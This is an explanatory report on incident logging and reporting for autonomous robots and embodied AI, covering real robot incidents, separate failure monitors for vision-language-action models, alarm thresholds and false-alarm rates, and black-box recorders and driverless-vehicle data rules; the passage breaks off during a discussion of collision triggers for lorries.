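# Incident logging and reporting duties for autonomous robots and embodied AI

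## What a robot incident is and who is involved

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid, a delivery robot, a drone or a driverless car. These machines sometimes hit someone, drop something or do something else that nobody wanted. Incident logging means keeping evidence of such events, and incident reporting means telling the maker, the people affected and sometimes a public authority about them. Aviation has had rules for both for decades. The rules for robots in homes, in shops and on pavements are newer and less extensive. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, judged that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not address the full range of risks.

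Embodied AI grew out of ordinary robotics, and Perlo and colleagues concede that the name is partly a marketing device. The control system, the hardware and software that choose and carry out the robot's actions, has changed. A traditional factory robot repeats motions that an engineer specified in advance, while many newer robots run a model that has learned from data how to move.

### From camera image to movement

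Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which use the same method as chatbots. The model behind a chatbot breaks text into small units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. A vision-language-action model does this with images and words in one sequence to control a robot. If someone asks a home robot to put a glass of milk on the table, software converts the instruction and the current camera image into tokens. From these, the model predicts tokens that represent a small movement, such as shifting the hand a few centimetres, turning the wrist or opening the fingers. Motor software carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

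A robot may have no written rule against putting a full glass on a sloping surface, so avoiding that mistake depends on whether its model learned to do so in training. Perlo and colleagues use a similar example, a glass of milk on a tilted table, to illustrate how a robot can do harm by accident. They also list badly specified goals, hardware faults and the "reality gap", the tendency of models trained in simulation to behave differently in a real room. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into layers, from perception through reasoning and planning to action, and point out that one misclassified object at the start can lead to a dangerous movement. This can happen even if every later step works correctly, because those steps rely on the initial classification.

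### Why these failures differ from those of a factory arm

Safety around a factory robot arm depends largely on a fence. If nobody can reach the arm, a wrong movement usually just ruins a part or delays production. A home or delivery robot has no fence, and the people around it include children, guests and strangers who never agreed to be there. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoids moving out of controlled industrial settings and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

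A robot's behaviour can also change overnight. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the US road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The regulator had been examining incidents between Waymo cars and school buses in Austin, Texas, since October. More incidents occurred on January 12 and 14, 2026, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is investigating the January 12 incident and similar ones. Anyone comparing incidents before and after the recall has to know which software each car was running at the time. This is even harder with robots that keep learning after they are sold. A product liability litigator, writing on the legal site Mondaq, asked what "design" an injured customer would be challenging in court if the robot's decision-making had changed since the purchase.

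An incident may leave no trace in a robot's hardware. In early 2026, a humanoid dancing for diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, swept dishes and chopsticks off a table, and three members of staff had to duck its arms while trying to restrain it. An employee said someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). Haidilao denied any malfunction and said the robot had too little room because a guest had asked for it to be brought closer to the table (Min, 2026, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*). Both accounts may be true, in which case no part failed and an engineer who took the robot apart would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be a button press and the robot's distance from the table, both of which are lost unless they were recorded.

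### Incident, near miss and undesirable behaviour

Undesirable behaviour is any action, or failure to act, that the maker, the operator or people nearby would want to prevent, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a home robot going to collect laundry might enter a bedroom where a guest is changing, or a robot might keep wiping a table after someone tells it to stop. Nothing breaks and nobody is hurt in either case, but most households would want to prevent both.

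An incident is an event in which undesirable behaviour caused or contributed to harm. For example, a robot drops a glass and someone cuts a foot on the pieces. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a robot leaves a pan of hot oil with its handle over the edge of the worktop and a parent moves the pan before a toddler can reach it.

Public registers make similar distinctions in slightly different words. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI events that separates an "incident", where harm happened, from a "hazard", where it might have. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies a collision in Chengdu, in which a humanoid injured an elderly spectator, as an incident because a malfunction directly caused the injury.

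Other cases are harder to classify. On March 5, 2026, a humanoid advertising an education centre in Macau stopped behind an elderly woman who had paused in a narrow lane to look at her phone. When she turned round, its lights alarmed her, and she felt unwell and went to hospital, according to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. Police said there was no physical contact or injury and reminded the man operating the robot to be careful, CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reported. A form that covers only injuries would miss the event. It is an incident under the definition above because stopping close behind a person in a narrow lane is something passers-by would want to prevent, and it contributed to a hospital visit.

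### Two events with disputed causes

In February 2025 a humanoid robot at a Chinese festival lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and security staff dragged it away. The robot was an H1 from the Chinese company Unitree. According to OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics*, it was 180 cm tall and weighed 47 kg, and staff intervened before it injured anyone. Reports disagree on the date and place. OODA Loop dates the event to February 6, while NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival, Internet Says 'So It Begins'* gives February 9. Both place it in the northern city of Tianjin, but the robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, writing in ScienceAlert, place it in Taishan, at the other end of the country.

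The cause is also unclear. The organisers spoke of a "robotic failure", which does little to explain the movement, and said that the robot had passed its safety tests. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor, attributes the movement to a programming or sensor error. Strathearn and Sobolewska describe a public argument over whether the robot attacked the woman in front of it or tripped. They note that the user steers an H1 with a handheld joystick, and they think the media were wrong to blame AI. A time-stamped record of the joystick commands and the balance sensors would make it much easier to tell a stumble from a bad command.

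The collision in Tallinn on October 26, 2026 did more harm, and more is known about it. At about 6 p.m. a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The municipal transport company, TLT, said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. TLT based its statement that the light was red on accounts from the bus driver and other road users. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, accepted that the robot had misread the signal. According to Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the company attributed the error to darkness, a lit billboard, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

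TLT also said that the robot left before the police came. Starship replied that, according to its telemetry (the data a robot sends back to the company), the robot stayed at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Both accounts can be true, since the robot could have waited several minutes and still left before an officer arrived. Starship contacted the police and opened an internal inquiry, and its robots had used this crossing more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). Some of those trips were presumably also after dark, so the company's explanation leaves open what was different that evening. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, links its entry to press reports but to no document from a regulator or court. For now, the account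 of why the robot ran the light comes from Starship, which also holds the telemetry.

### Who is involved and what each can see

The robot's sensors could have registered the blow from the bus in Tallinn, but could hardly have detected people falling over inside the bus. Different parties nearly always know different parts of an event, and the table shows who usually knows what. One organisation may fill several of the roles, and contracts can widen or narrow what information each receives.

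| Party | Role | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Builds the machine | Hardware design, data sent back by the robot, patterns across many robots | What people in the room saw and suffered |
| Supplier of the AI model | Trains the model that chooses actions | Training data, test results, differences between versions | Most of what happens after delivery |
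| Integrator | Combines model, sensors and body into a working product | Settings, safety limits, how the parts interact | Daily use after handover |
| Operator | Runs the robot in use | Place, task, staff accounts, complaints | The inner workings of the model |
| Remote human operator | Watches or steers from a distance | The live camera view and their own commands | Anything outside the camera's view |
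| Owner | Has bought or leased the robot | What someone asked it to do, and the aftermath | Raw logs, unless the maker provides them |
| Bystander | Happens to be nearby | The robot's outward behaviour, their own injury | Who runs the robot and what it recorded |
| Authority | Police, regulator or accident investigator | The scene, witnesses, whatever others report or hand over | Events that nobody reports |

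In a household, the owner of a robot is often also its operator. In the Macau incident, an education centre owned the robot and a man in his 50s was operating it. The centre said the robot was using a mixture of programmed movement and remote control. To find out why it stopped where it did, an investigator would first need to know whether it was following its program or being controlled remotely at that moment.

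Remote operators matter more than the marketing of "autonomous" robots suggests. The litigator on Mondaq says that NEO, 1X's home humanoid, is roughly 60 to 70 per cent autonomous. A person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset helps with the rest and can see into the buyer's home. That person may be the best witness to an accident, and may also have caused it. Estonian law treats the remote operator of a taxi as its driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reported that, after a crash involving one of these taxis in Tallinn, the company running it blamed human error and said its systems had worked normally.

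Authorities often start from what a company tells them. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, about the crash the same day. A household whose robot knocks over a visitor has no remote agent to call the emergency services, and the visitor may not know which company to ask for the recording.

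### How many robots, and three tasks

Counts of robots in use are incomplete, and the most striking figures measure production. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official at its industry ministry expected more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times. These figures don't distinguish robots in daily use from those in laboratories, showrooms or warehouses. The analyst Dan Ives estimates that roughly 5,000 delivery robots are in service across the United States, with 8,000 expected within three years, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. Starship alone has made 11 million deliveries in seven countries, Rhein-Zeitung reported. Humanoid robots for the home are also on sale. The litigator on Mondaq lists NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and Unitree's smaller R1 at $4,900.

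Even a modest fleet produces many events. A company with 1,000 home robots, each doing 200 tasks a day, has 200,000 task runs a day. If one run in 10,000 involves undesirable behaviour, the company has 20 such events a day, or about 7,300 a year. Someone has to make sure these events are recorded, which requires a device or software that stores what the robot sensed, decided and did. Some researchers call this recorder an "ethical black box". Someone also has to sort the events, because a team that can study only a handful closely each week cannot give all 140 the same attention, and a bedroom door opened at the wrong moment may deserve more attention than a broken plate. Finally, someone has to decide whom to notify, such as the household, the manufacturer or a public authority. The law on personal data breaches offers the most developed model for that decision.

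## Detecting undesirable behaviour with a monitor separate from the control system

An operator can sort and report only the events it notices, and a robot's own log of them may be wrong. Starship said its delivery robot in Tallinn misread the pedestrian signal. If the control system had logged that light as green, the same error would have both sent the robot into the road and made the log look normal, with entries showing that the robot arrived at the crossing, detected a green light and crossed.

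Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that watches the robot and flags undesirable behaviour but does not choose its ordinary actions. A monitor helps only if it can be right when the control system is wrong, which depends on what the two share. In Tallinn, a monitor that relied on the control system's reading of "green" would have raised no alarm. One with its own camera might have read the light correctly, unless the lit billboard caused the same error. A radar that detected an approaching bus would have justified an alarm whatever the light's colour.

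### Degrees of separation

The table sets out five degrees of separation between monitor and control system.

| Arrangement | Shared failures it removes | What the two still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Very few, though a second test may catch a bad output | Crashes, memory faults, sensors, errors inside the model | Close to nothing |
| Separate process on the same computer | A crash or freeze in the control software | Processor, operating system, power, sensors | Computing capacity and a second program to maintain |
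| Separate processor | Overload, overheating or failure of the main computer | Sensors, calibration, often the power supply | Extra hardware, wiring and energy |
| Separate sensors | A dirty, blocked or badly calibrated camera | The designers' assumptions about what is dangerous | More parts to calibrate, and perhaps another camera in the home |
| Separate organisation | The maker's interest in the result, and one team's blind spots | Any data that the maker selects and supplies | Contracts, fees, data access, slower response |

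An arrangement lower in the table does not necessarily include the ones above it. For example, an outside firm that receives only the manufacturer's logs has no stake in the result, but it relies on the same evidence as the manufacturer, which may be wrong. Duplicate parts may also be less independent than they appear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety engineering for robots, warns that redundant components may depend on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply.

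Most detectors in recent research sit near the top of the table, for good reason. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that the numbers inside a vision-language-action model often shift in a recognisable way when a task is going wrong. An outside camera cannot detect this shift, but the *SAFE* detector reads it in under a millisecond. However, if the control process freezes, the detector stops too. A robot can use both arrangements, with a detector inside the model for early signs of trouble and separate hardware for dangers that need an immediate response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force and collision protection stay independent of the model that plans the task, and that the model be unable to override it.

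### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor checks readings against set limits, such as the force at the wrist, the speed of each joint, the distance to the nearest person and the robot's position on a floor plan. The monitor can detect, for example, that the hand is moving faster than the maker allows with someone within a metre, or that the robot has entered a bedroom that the household has closed to it. It then outputs a flag with the time and the value, sometimes with a command to slow down or stop.

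Comparing a robot's speed and force with fixed limits takes little computing power, so the monitor can have its own processor and sensors, and anyone can check afterwards whether it worked. But fixed limits don't adjust to the situation, and a push that is harmless against a door can be dangerous if a toddler is standing behind it. The limits also become outdated when the robot picks something up, because a new tool or a heavy load changes the braking distance and the pressure of any contact. For example, a speed limit that suits an empty hand may be too high when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

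### Learned detectors

A learned detector turns camera images, the model's planned movements or internal values into a score that rises as trouble becomes more likely. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two such scores.

The first measures how unusual the situation is. At each step, the software compares the numbers from the model's last layer with those the training data produced. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the training data rarely varied in that direction. A high score means the robot is in a state unlike those it was trained on.

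The second score measures how much the robot's successive plans disagree. These models usually plan several movements ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again, so each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the old one. If the old plan moved the hand left over the next half second and the new one moves it right, the score goes up. Since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason, the software averages the disagreement over time so that only persistent changes raise an alarm. The combined detector raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold.

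Neither score requires examples of failure. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, train a small network on both successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each run ended. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such training partly teaches a network what a failed run looks like after the mistake. They instead train on the period before the failure, and their detector also identifies the likely kind of failure, such as a bad grasp. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) add a forecast of a proposed action's outcome, so that a warning can come before the robot carries out the action.

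### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary words. As a monitor, it receives a few camera frames, the resident's instruction and a question such as "Is the robot doing what the person asked, and is anyone in danger?" It answers yes or no, usually with a reason. It might flag a robot that keeps wiping after someone has told it to stop. That behaviour breaks no force limit, and a learned detector may classify it as steady. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding this kind of check because their own method can miss a robot that ignores an instruction.

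Speed is the main practical obstacle to using a large model as the monitor. Gu and colleagues consider the delay from querying one significant for a robot that must act in real time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares its detector with a rival that normally includes a vision-language model, but omits that model to keep the rival as close to real time as possible. A slow check is still useful for deciding which clips to keep, since a few seconds' delay matters little there.

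Developers build vision-language-action models on top of pretrained vision-language models. If a robot's control system and its monitor are built on the same pretrained model, both may misinterpret the same scene, even if they run on separate computers and use separate cameras. A manufacturer that wants an independent monitor should therefore find out which pretrained model each one uses.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

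Several of these groups use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to choose the score at which a learned detector raises an alarm. The method calculates this threshold from runs that went well.

Suppose a maker has 100 successful runs and will accept false alarms in at most 5 per cent of successful runs. It records the highest score in each run, sorts the 100 results from lowest to highest and uses the 96th as the threshold. (The position is 95 per cent of 101, one more than the number of runs, rounded up.) If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is five in 101, just under 5 per cent.

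Gu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the task, because scores rise and fall even when all goes well. *FailureSpot* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Seligmann and colleagues keep the threshold constant because their tasks vary too much in length.

By the same rule, a 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 good runs, a 1 per cent limit 99, and a 0.1 per cent limit 999. Seligmann and colleagues had 20 runs and a 5 per cent limit, which puts the threshold at the highest score. They note that one odd run can then raise the threshold and make the detector miss many failures. In one test, their measure of unusual situations, used alone, caught only 7 per cent of failures.

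A fleet with 200,000 runs a day could collect 999 runs in minutes. Confirming that those runs were good and that future runs will resemble them is harder. The guarantee holds only if future runs do resemble them. In its usual form it covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### What the detectors achieved in tests

Xu and colleagues trained their detectors only on successes, because failures are too varied to collect in full. In hardware tests, a two-armed Franka robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 74 per cent across settings when using the best detector in each. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On average, alarms came before a successful run would have finished.

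False alarms rose sharply when the scene changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped the usual white or grey cloth for a green one. With thresholds set in the ordinary scene, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting thresholds separately for each scene helped, but a maker cannot collect successful runs in every customer's kitchen before delivery.

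Failures are also hard to detect on new tasks. Gu and colleagues gave a one-armed Franka robot 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They trained detectors on ten tasks and tested them on the other three. No method scored above 64 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means that every failed run is ranked above every successful one. In simulation, their best detector averaged 78 on new tasks. On three of the five test sets, there were more false alarms than the guarantee allowed.

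Seligmann and colleagues tested two robot models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each. Results depended heavily on the combination of model and task. On a precise task with blocks, the combined detector caught 52 per cent of X-VLA's failures and raised no false alarms. On the same task, it caught 82 per cent of π0.5's failures but wrongly flagged 14 per cent of good runs. On a drawer task with X-VLA, it caught 96 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of good runs. The detector added only one to three milliseconds to each prediction. The researchers say that nobody should rely on it alone for safety around people.

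Later work tries to set thresholds that stay reliable when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes. Podolinsky and colleagues set a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures. On new tasks, their false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of the runs in which they could certify a threshold, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for the other methods they tested. This is a large improvement, but in the worst case the limit still failed in 60 per cent of those runs.

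A monitor can also raise the alarm too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved a simulated robot's state at regular points and replayed the task from each to find when success was still possible. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any point that met their test of at least an even chance of success if the robot continued. In those 14, the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A monitor that raised an alarm when the hand stopped making progress did so at step 133 on average. An alarm at that stage could still preserve a useful recording, but it usually came too late to save the task.

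### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of the 200,000 daily task runs in the fleet of 1,000 home robots involve undesirable behaviour, and that the monitor catches 90 of them. This rate of undesirable behaviour is five times that in the earlier example, so a smaller share of the monitor's alerts would be false.

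With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,900 good runs. Of some 2,090 alarms, only 90 are real, so the precision (the share of alarms that are true) is about 4 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent leaves about 200 false alarms and raises precision to 31 per cent. The general formula is

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of runs that are undesirable, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.045 per cent, or one false alarm in some 2,200 good runs. With only 20 undesirable runs a day, as in the earlier example, precision at a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate drops to 8 per cent.

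This is why precision figures from a laboratory do not carry over to a fleet. On the drawer task, 89 per cent of the alarms in Seligmann and colleagues' test were real, but the robot failed in more than a third of the runs. In the fleet, the same detector, with its 7 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise about 14,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. Buyers comparing monitors should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate, the catch rate and the test conditions, and then work out the precision for their own robots.

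A second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 per cent of undesirable runs and wrongly flag 1 per cent of good ones, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag a run. With independent errors, false alarms fall from 2,000 to about 20 a day. The pair still catches 81 of the 100 undesirable runs, and precision reaches 80 per cent. Most of that gain disappears if both monitors use the same camera and sunlight on the lens causes them to make the same errors. Separate sensors may cost more, but they spare people from reviewing hundreds of false alarms.

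### What monitors miss

Nearly all these experiments define failure as not finishing the task, but much undesirable behaviour occurs in tasks that the robot finishes. A robot that walks in on a guest who is changing succeeds under this definition if it fetches the laundry. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls a completed task an "unsafe success" if it broke a safety rule or exceeded the robot's authority. The definition also counts it as a failure when a robot gives up on a stiff jar lid and gently puts the jar down, though nobody would mind. High scores in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a detector would find the events that households care about.

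Tests can also overstate how well a detector works when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures were runs that reached the time limit. A score that only counted elapsed steps separated them perfectly from the successes, without any information about what the robot was doing. Gu and colleagues corrected for this in one of their simulations by comparing runs at equal length.

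Harm that builds up gradually is hard to detect because no single action looks wrong. A robot that helps someone out of a chair might pull slightly too hard every morning, staying below the force limit each time, until the person has a sore shoulder. A monitor that checks each run separately would not flag this. Tracking the robot over weeks may show a pattern, such as more repeated attempts, weaker grasps or more frequent human corrections.

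Social harm depends on facts that sensors rarely capture. The humanoid in Macau did not touch the woman it alarmed, and a distance limit loose enough for a narrow lane might have allowed it to stand where it did. Whether a robot can acceptably stand behind someone depends on whether that person knows it is there. A vision-language model might recognise some of these situations, but only if someone has thought to ask it about them. A person who objects may be the most reliable detector of behaviour that nobody thought to define. A "that was wrong" button or a spoken equivalent would let people in the household act as the monitor, with senses and judgement separate from the robot's, at little cost.

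Monitors can also receive stale data, run with the wrong threshold or lose their connection. An empty list of alarms can mean either that there was nothing to report or that the monitor had stopped working. A regular signal that the monitor is running helps distinguish the two. Occasional staged events, such as a deliberate entry into a closed zone, test whether it still detects what it should.

### Recording an event and stopping the robot

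A monitor that only records is still practical if it is wrong fairly often. In the fleet example, 2,000 false alarms a day would take up storage and some reviewing time. If each alarm stopped the robot, every household would have about two needless interruptions a day, and many people would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms a stopping rule can raise before it does more harm than good. In their simulation, an alarm ends the attempt and the robot starts again. They counted each restart as 1 unit and a typical successful run as 0.1. The monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88 per cent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent against a target of 5. By their figures, about 14 of every 100 runs fail, and the monitor catches 12 of them. Ending those 12 early saves time worth about 1.1 units,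 but the monitor also interrupts about six runs that would have succeeded, which loses nearly 8. To break even, it would have to keep false alarms to about 1 per cent.

Under this cost model, even a detector that recognised every failure at once would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent to be worth using. None of the real monitors in the study clearly did better than never stopping the robot when its model was strong, though one sometimes helped with weaker models, which failed more often. Replacing a full restart with a short scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release the object and pulls back, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear net benefit for the strong models.

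This calculation counts only time. If a missed failure could scald a child, a household would accept far more needless stops, and the break-even rate would be much higher. The calculation is a reason not to stop a robot whenever a learned score looks bad, but it is barely relevant to a force limit that protects a hand.

Stopping can itself cause harm. A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually freeze safely, but a humanoid that cuts its motors mid-step may fall on someone, and one supporting a person may drop them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore calls for a response that fits the situation, such as setting the load down, backing away slowly or holding still with less force.

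The monitor's records are also harder to interpret when it can stop the robot. If the robot halts with a glass near the edge of a table and the glass doesn't break, the log cannot show whether the monitor prevented a breakage or interrupted a normal movement. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could restore their simulation and run it with and without the stop, but an operator cannot do this in a real kitchen. Fewer breakages after a software update might mean that the robot has improved or that the monitor is stopping it more often. For low-risk alarms, an operator can partly resolve this by letting a random sample of runs continue and counting how many go wrong.

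Two thresholds avoid much of the conflict between saving enough data and limiting needless stops. Crossing the low threshold saves data, and crossing the high one, which is backed by fixed limits on separate hardware, interrupts the robot. Each stop command also needs its own time-stamped entry, kept apart from the control system's log. Otherwise, when a robot drops a tray, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model released it or the monitor cut power to the hand.

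## What the recorder stores, how it is protected and how long it is kept

A monitor's alarm is of little use to later investigators unless the robot keeps evidence of what triggered it. Most robot recorder designs start from the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958 and which logs more than 1,000 parameters on a modern plane. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records their sensor readings and internal state. They argued that this record is critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without such openness.

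The comparison with aircraft has limits. Pilots know about the recorder and accept it as part of the job, whereas a home robot's recorder may store pictures of children and guests. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea of a robot recorder but noted that researchers still had to work out which data to record, how often, over what period and how to keep them private. Nine years later, engineers and regulators have answered these questions much more fully for cars than for home robots.

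### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots designed to interact with people. The standard has three types of record. One "meta data" record gives the names of the robot, its maker and a responsible person, with contact details. One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which can hold motor positions, sensor readings, camera stills, sound clips, spoken commands, and the robot's decisions with the reason for each.

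In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". The same record shows that two of the robot's eight infrared sensors gave higher readings than the other six, so an investigator can check the stated reason against the sensor data.

Winfield had begun coding a version for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, the year before. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) reports that this version logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code, such as 2 for "turn left". A programmer adapting it to another robot would rewrite only the list of data fields and the function that fetches the data. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project also built and tested a version for the MIRO robot. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a similar general-purpose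 recorder, in which a configuration file lists the robot's data sources and filters convert their messages to a common format.

A recorder that works on many simple robots is therefore feasible, but a robot run by a vision-language-action model is harder to record. The e-puck chooses from a short list of actions that a programmer has numbered, whereas a vision-language-action model produces a stream of small movements, usually without an explanation for any of them. The best substitute for an explanation is often a record that makes it possible to run the same model again on the same input. This requires storing the exact model version, the image, the instruction and any random numbers the software used.

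The draft standard falls short of this. Apart from times, sizes and checksums, every field in a robot data record is optional. The recorder's version number is compulsory, but the robot's is not. There is no dedicated field for an AI model's version, although a maker could put it in a custom field. The standard also suggests low sampling rates of one motor reading every two seconds and one image every ten seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels a metre between motor readings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a UN working group updating the rules on crash recorders in cars chose ten samples a second rather than two, despite industry objections to the burden.

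### What a usable record contains

Suppose a home robot drops a tray. The table lists the entries an investigator would need and what each might show.

| Entry | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen? | The hand opened 0.2 seconds after a stop command |
| Software and model version | Which version of the robot was this? | An update installed the night before |
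| Task or instruction | What had someone asked for? | "Take the tray to the living room" |
| Sensor input | What could the robot detect? | A camera image with a child in the doorway |
| Proposed action | What did the model choose? | Keep hold of the tray and turn left |
| Executed action | What did the motors do? | The hand opened |
| Monitor alarms | Did a monitor flag trouble or intervene? | A stop command at the force limit |
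| Human or remote intervention | Was a person steering? | A remote operator had disconnected a minute earlier |
| Outcome | What harm followed? | A broken cup and a scalded foot |

With these entries, the investigator can see that the model's plan was to keep holding the tray and that the hand opened after the monitor's stop command. If the monitor's clock ran half a second fast, the log would show the stop after the drop and mislead the investigator about the cause. Winfield and colleagues store both the recorder's time and the robot's own for this reason. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which uses the humanoid Pepper as its example, also recommends recording both the position the software demanded of each joint and the position the joint reached.

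The outcome is the hardest field to fill automatically. The delivery robot in Tallinn had no sensor inside the bus where passengers fell, and a home robot may not detect that a guest has a bruise. Someone has to add this information later, and should do so in a new entry with their name and the time, so that the original record stays unaltered.

The robot does not record all of the evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators also need organisational context, such as design changes after release and the approvals behind them. If an engineer raises the speed limit in an update, the robot can log the new limit, but only the company can say who approved it and why.

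A robot's record may be the only evidence of some events. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, notes that a driverless system could provide the only account of a collision. Much the same is true of a robot alone in a kitchen with someone who has dementia.

### Ring buffers and triggers

Few recorders keep all their data, and many use a ring buffer, a fixed amount of storage in which new data overwrite the oldest. The ethical black box works this way, so if a robot keeps running after an incident, new data will eventually overwrite the evidence unless something protects it. When a set condition occurs, a trigger protects the evidence by making the recorder copy part of the buffer to storage that it does not overwrite.

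The most detailed rules of this kind cover the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the recorder that new UN rules require in driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They become binding unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30.

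A DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. The first is a log of time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the driving system on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, and when the system falls back to a safer state, according to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*. These entries take up little space. The second is a time series, a run of closely spaced measurements of the vehicle's motion and its sensors, which the DSSAD saves around a trigger such as a collision. In April 2026 the working group agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

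If a collision happens at 14:03:20, the buffer already holds the images from 14:03:13 onward. The recorder continues until 14:03:27 and then saves all 14 seconds, including the seven before the collision, which would be lost without the buffer.

Collisions make simple triggers because there is an impact to measure. Near misses are harder to detect, and the UN group has left them for a second phase of work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A very short time usually means danger on a road, but in a home the same trigger would fire whenever the robot handed someone a cup, unless the software also took account of the task.

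### The dispute over triggers for lorries

Regulators have already debated this issue for heavy vehicles. A 20-tonne lorry that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 0.2 km/h from the impact itself, so a sensor triggered by a sudden change of speed may not register the collision.

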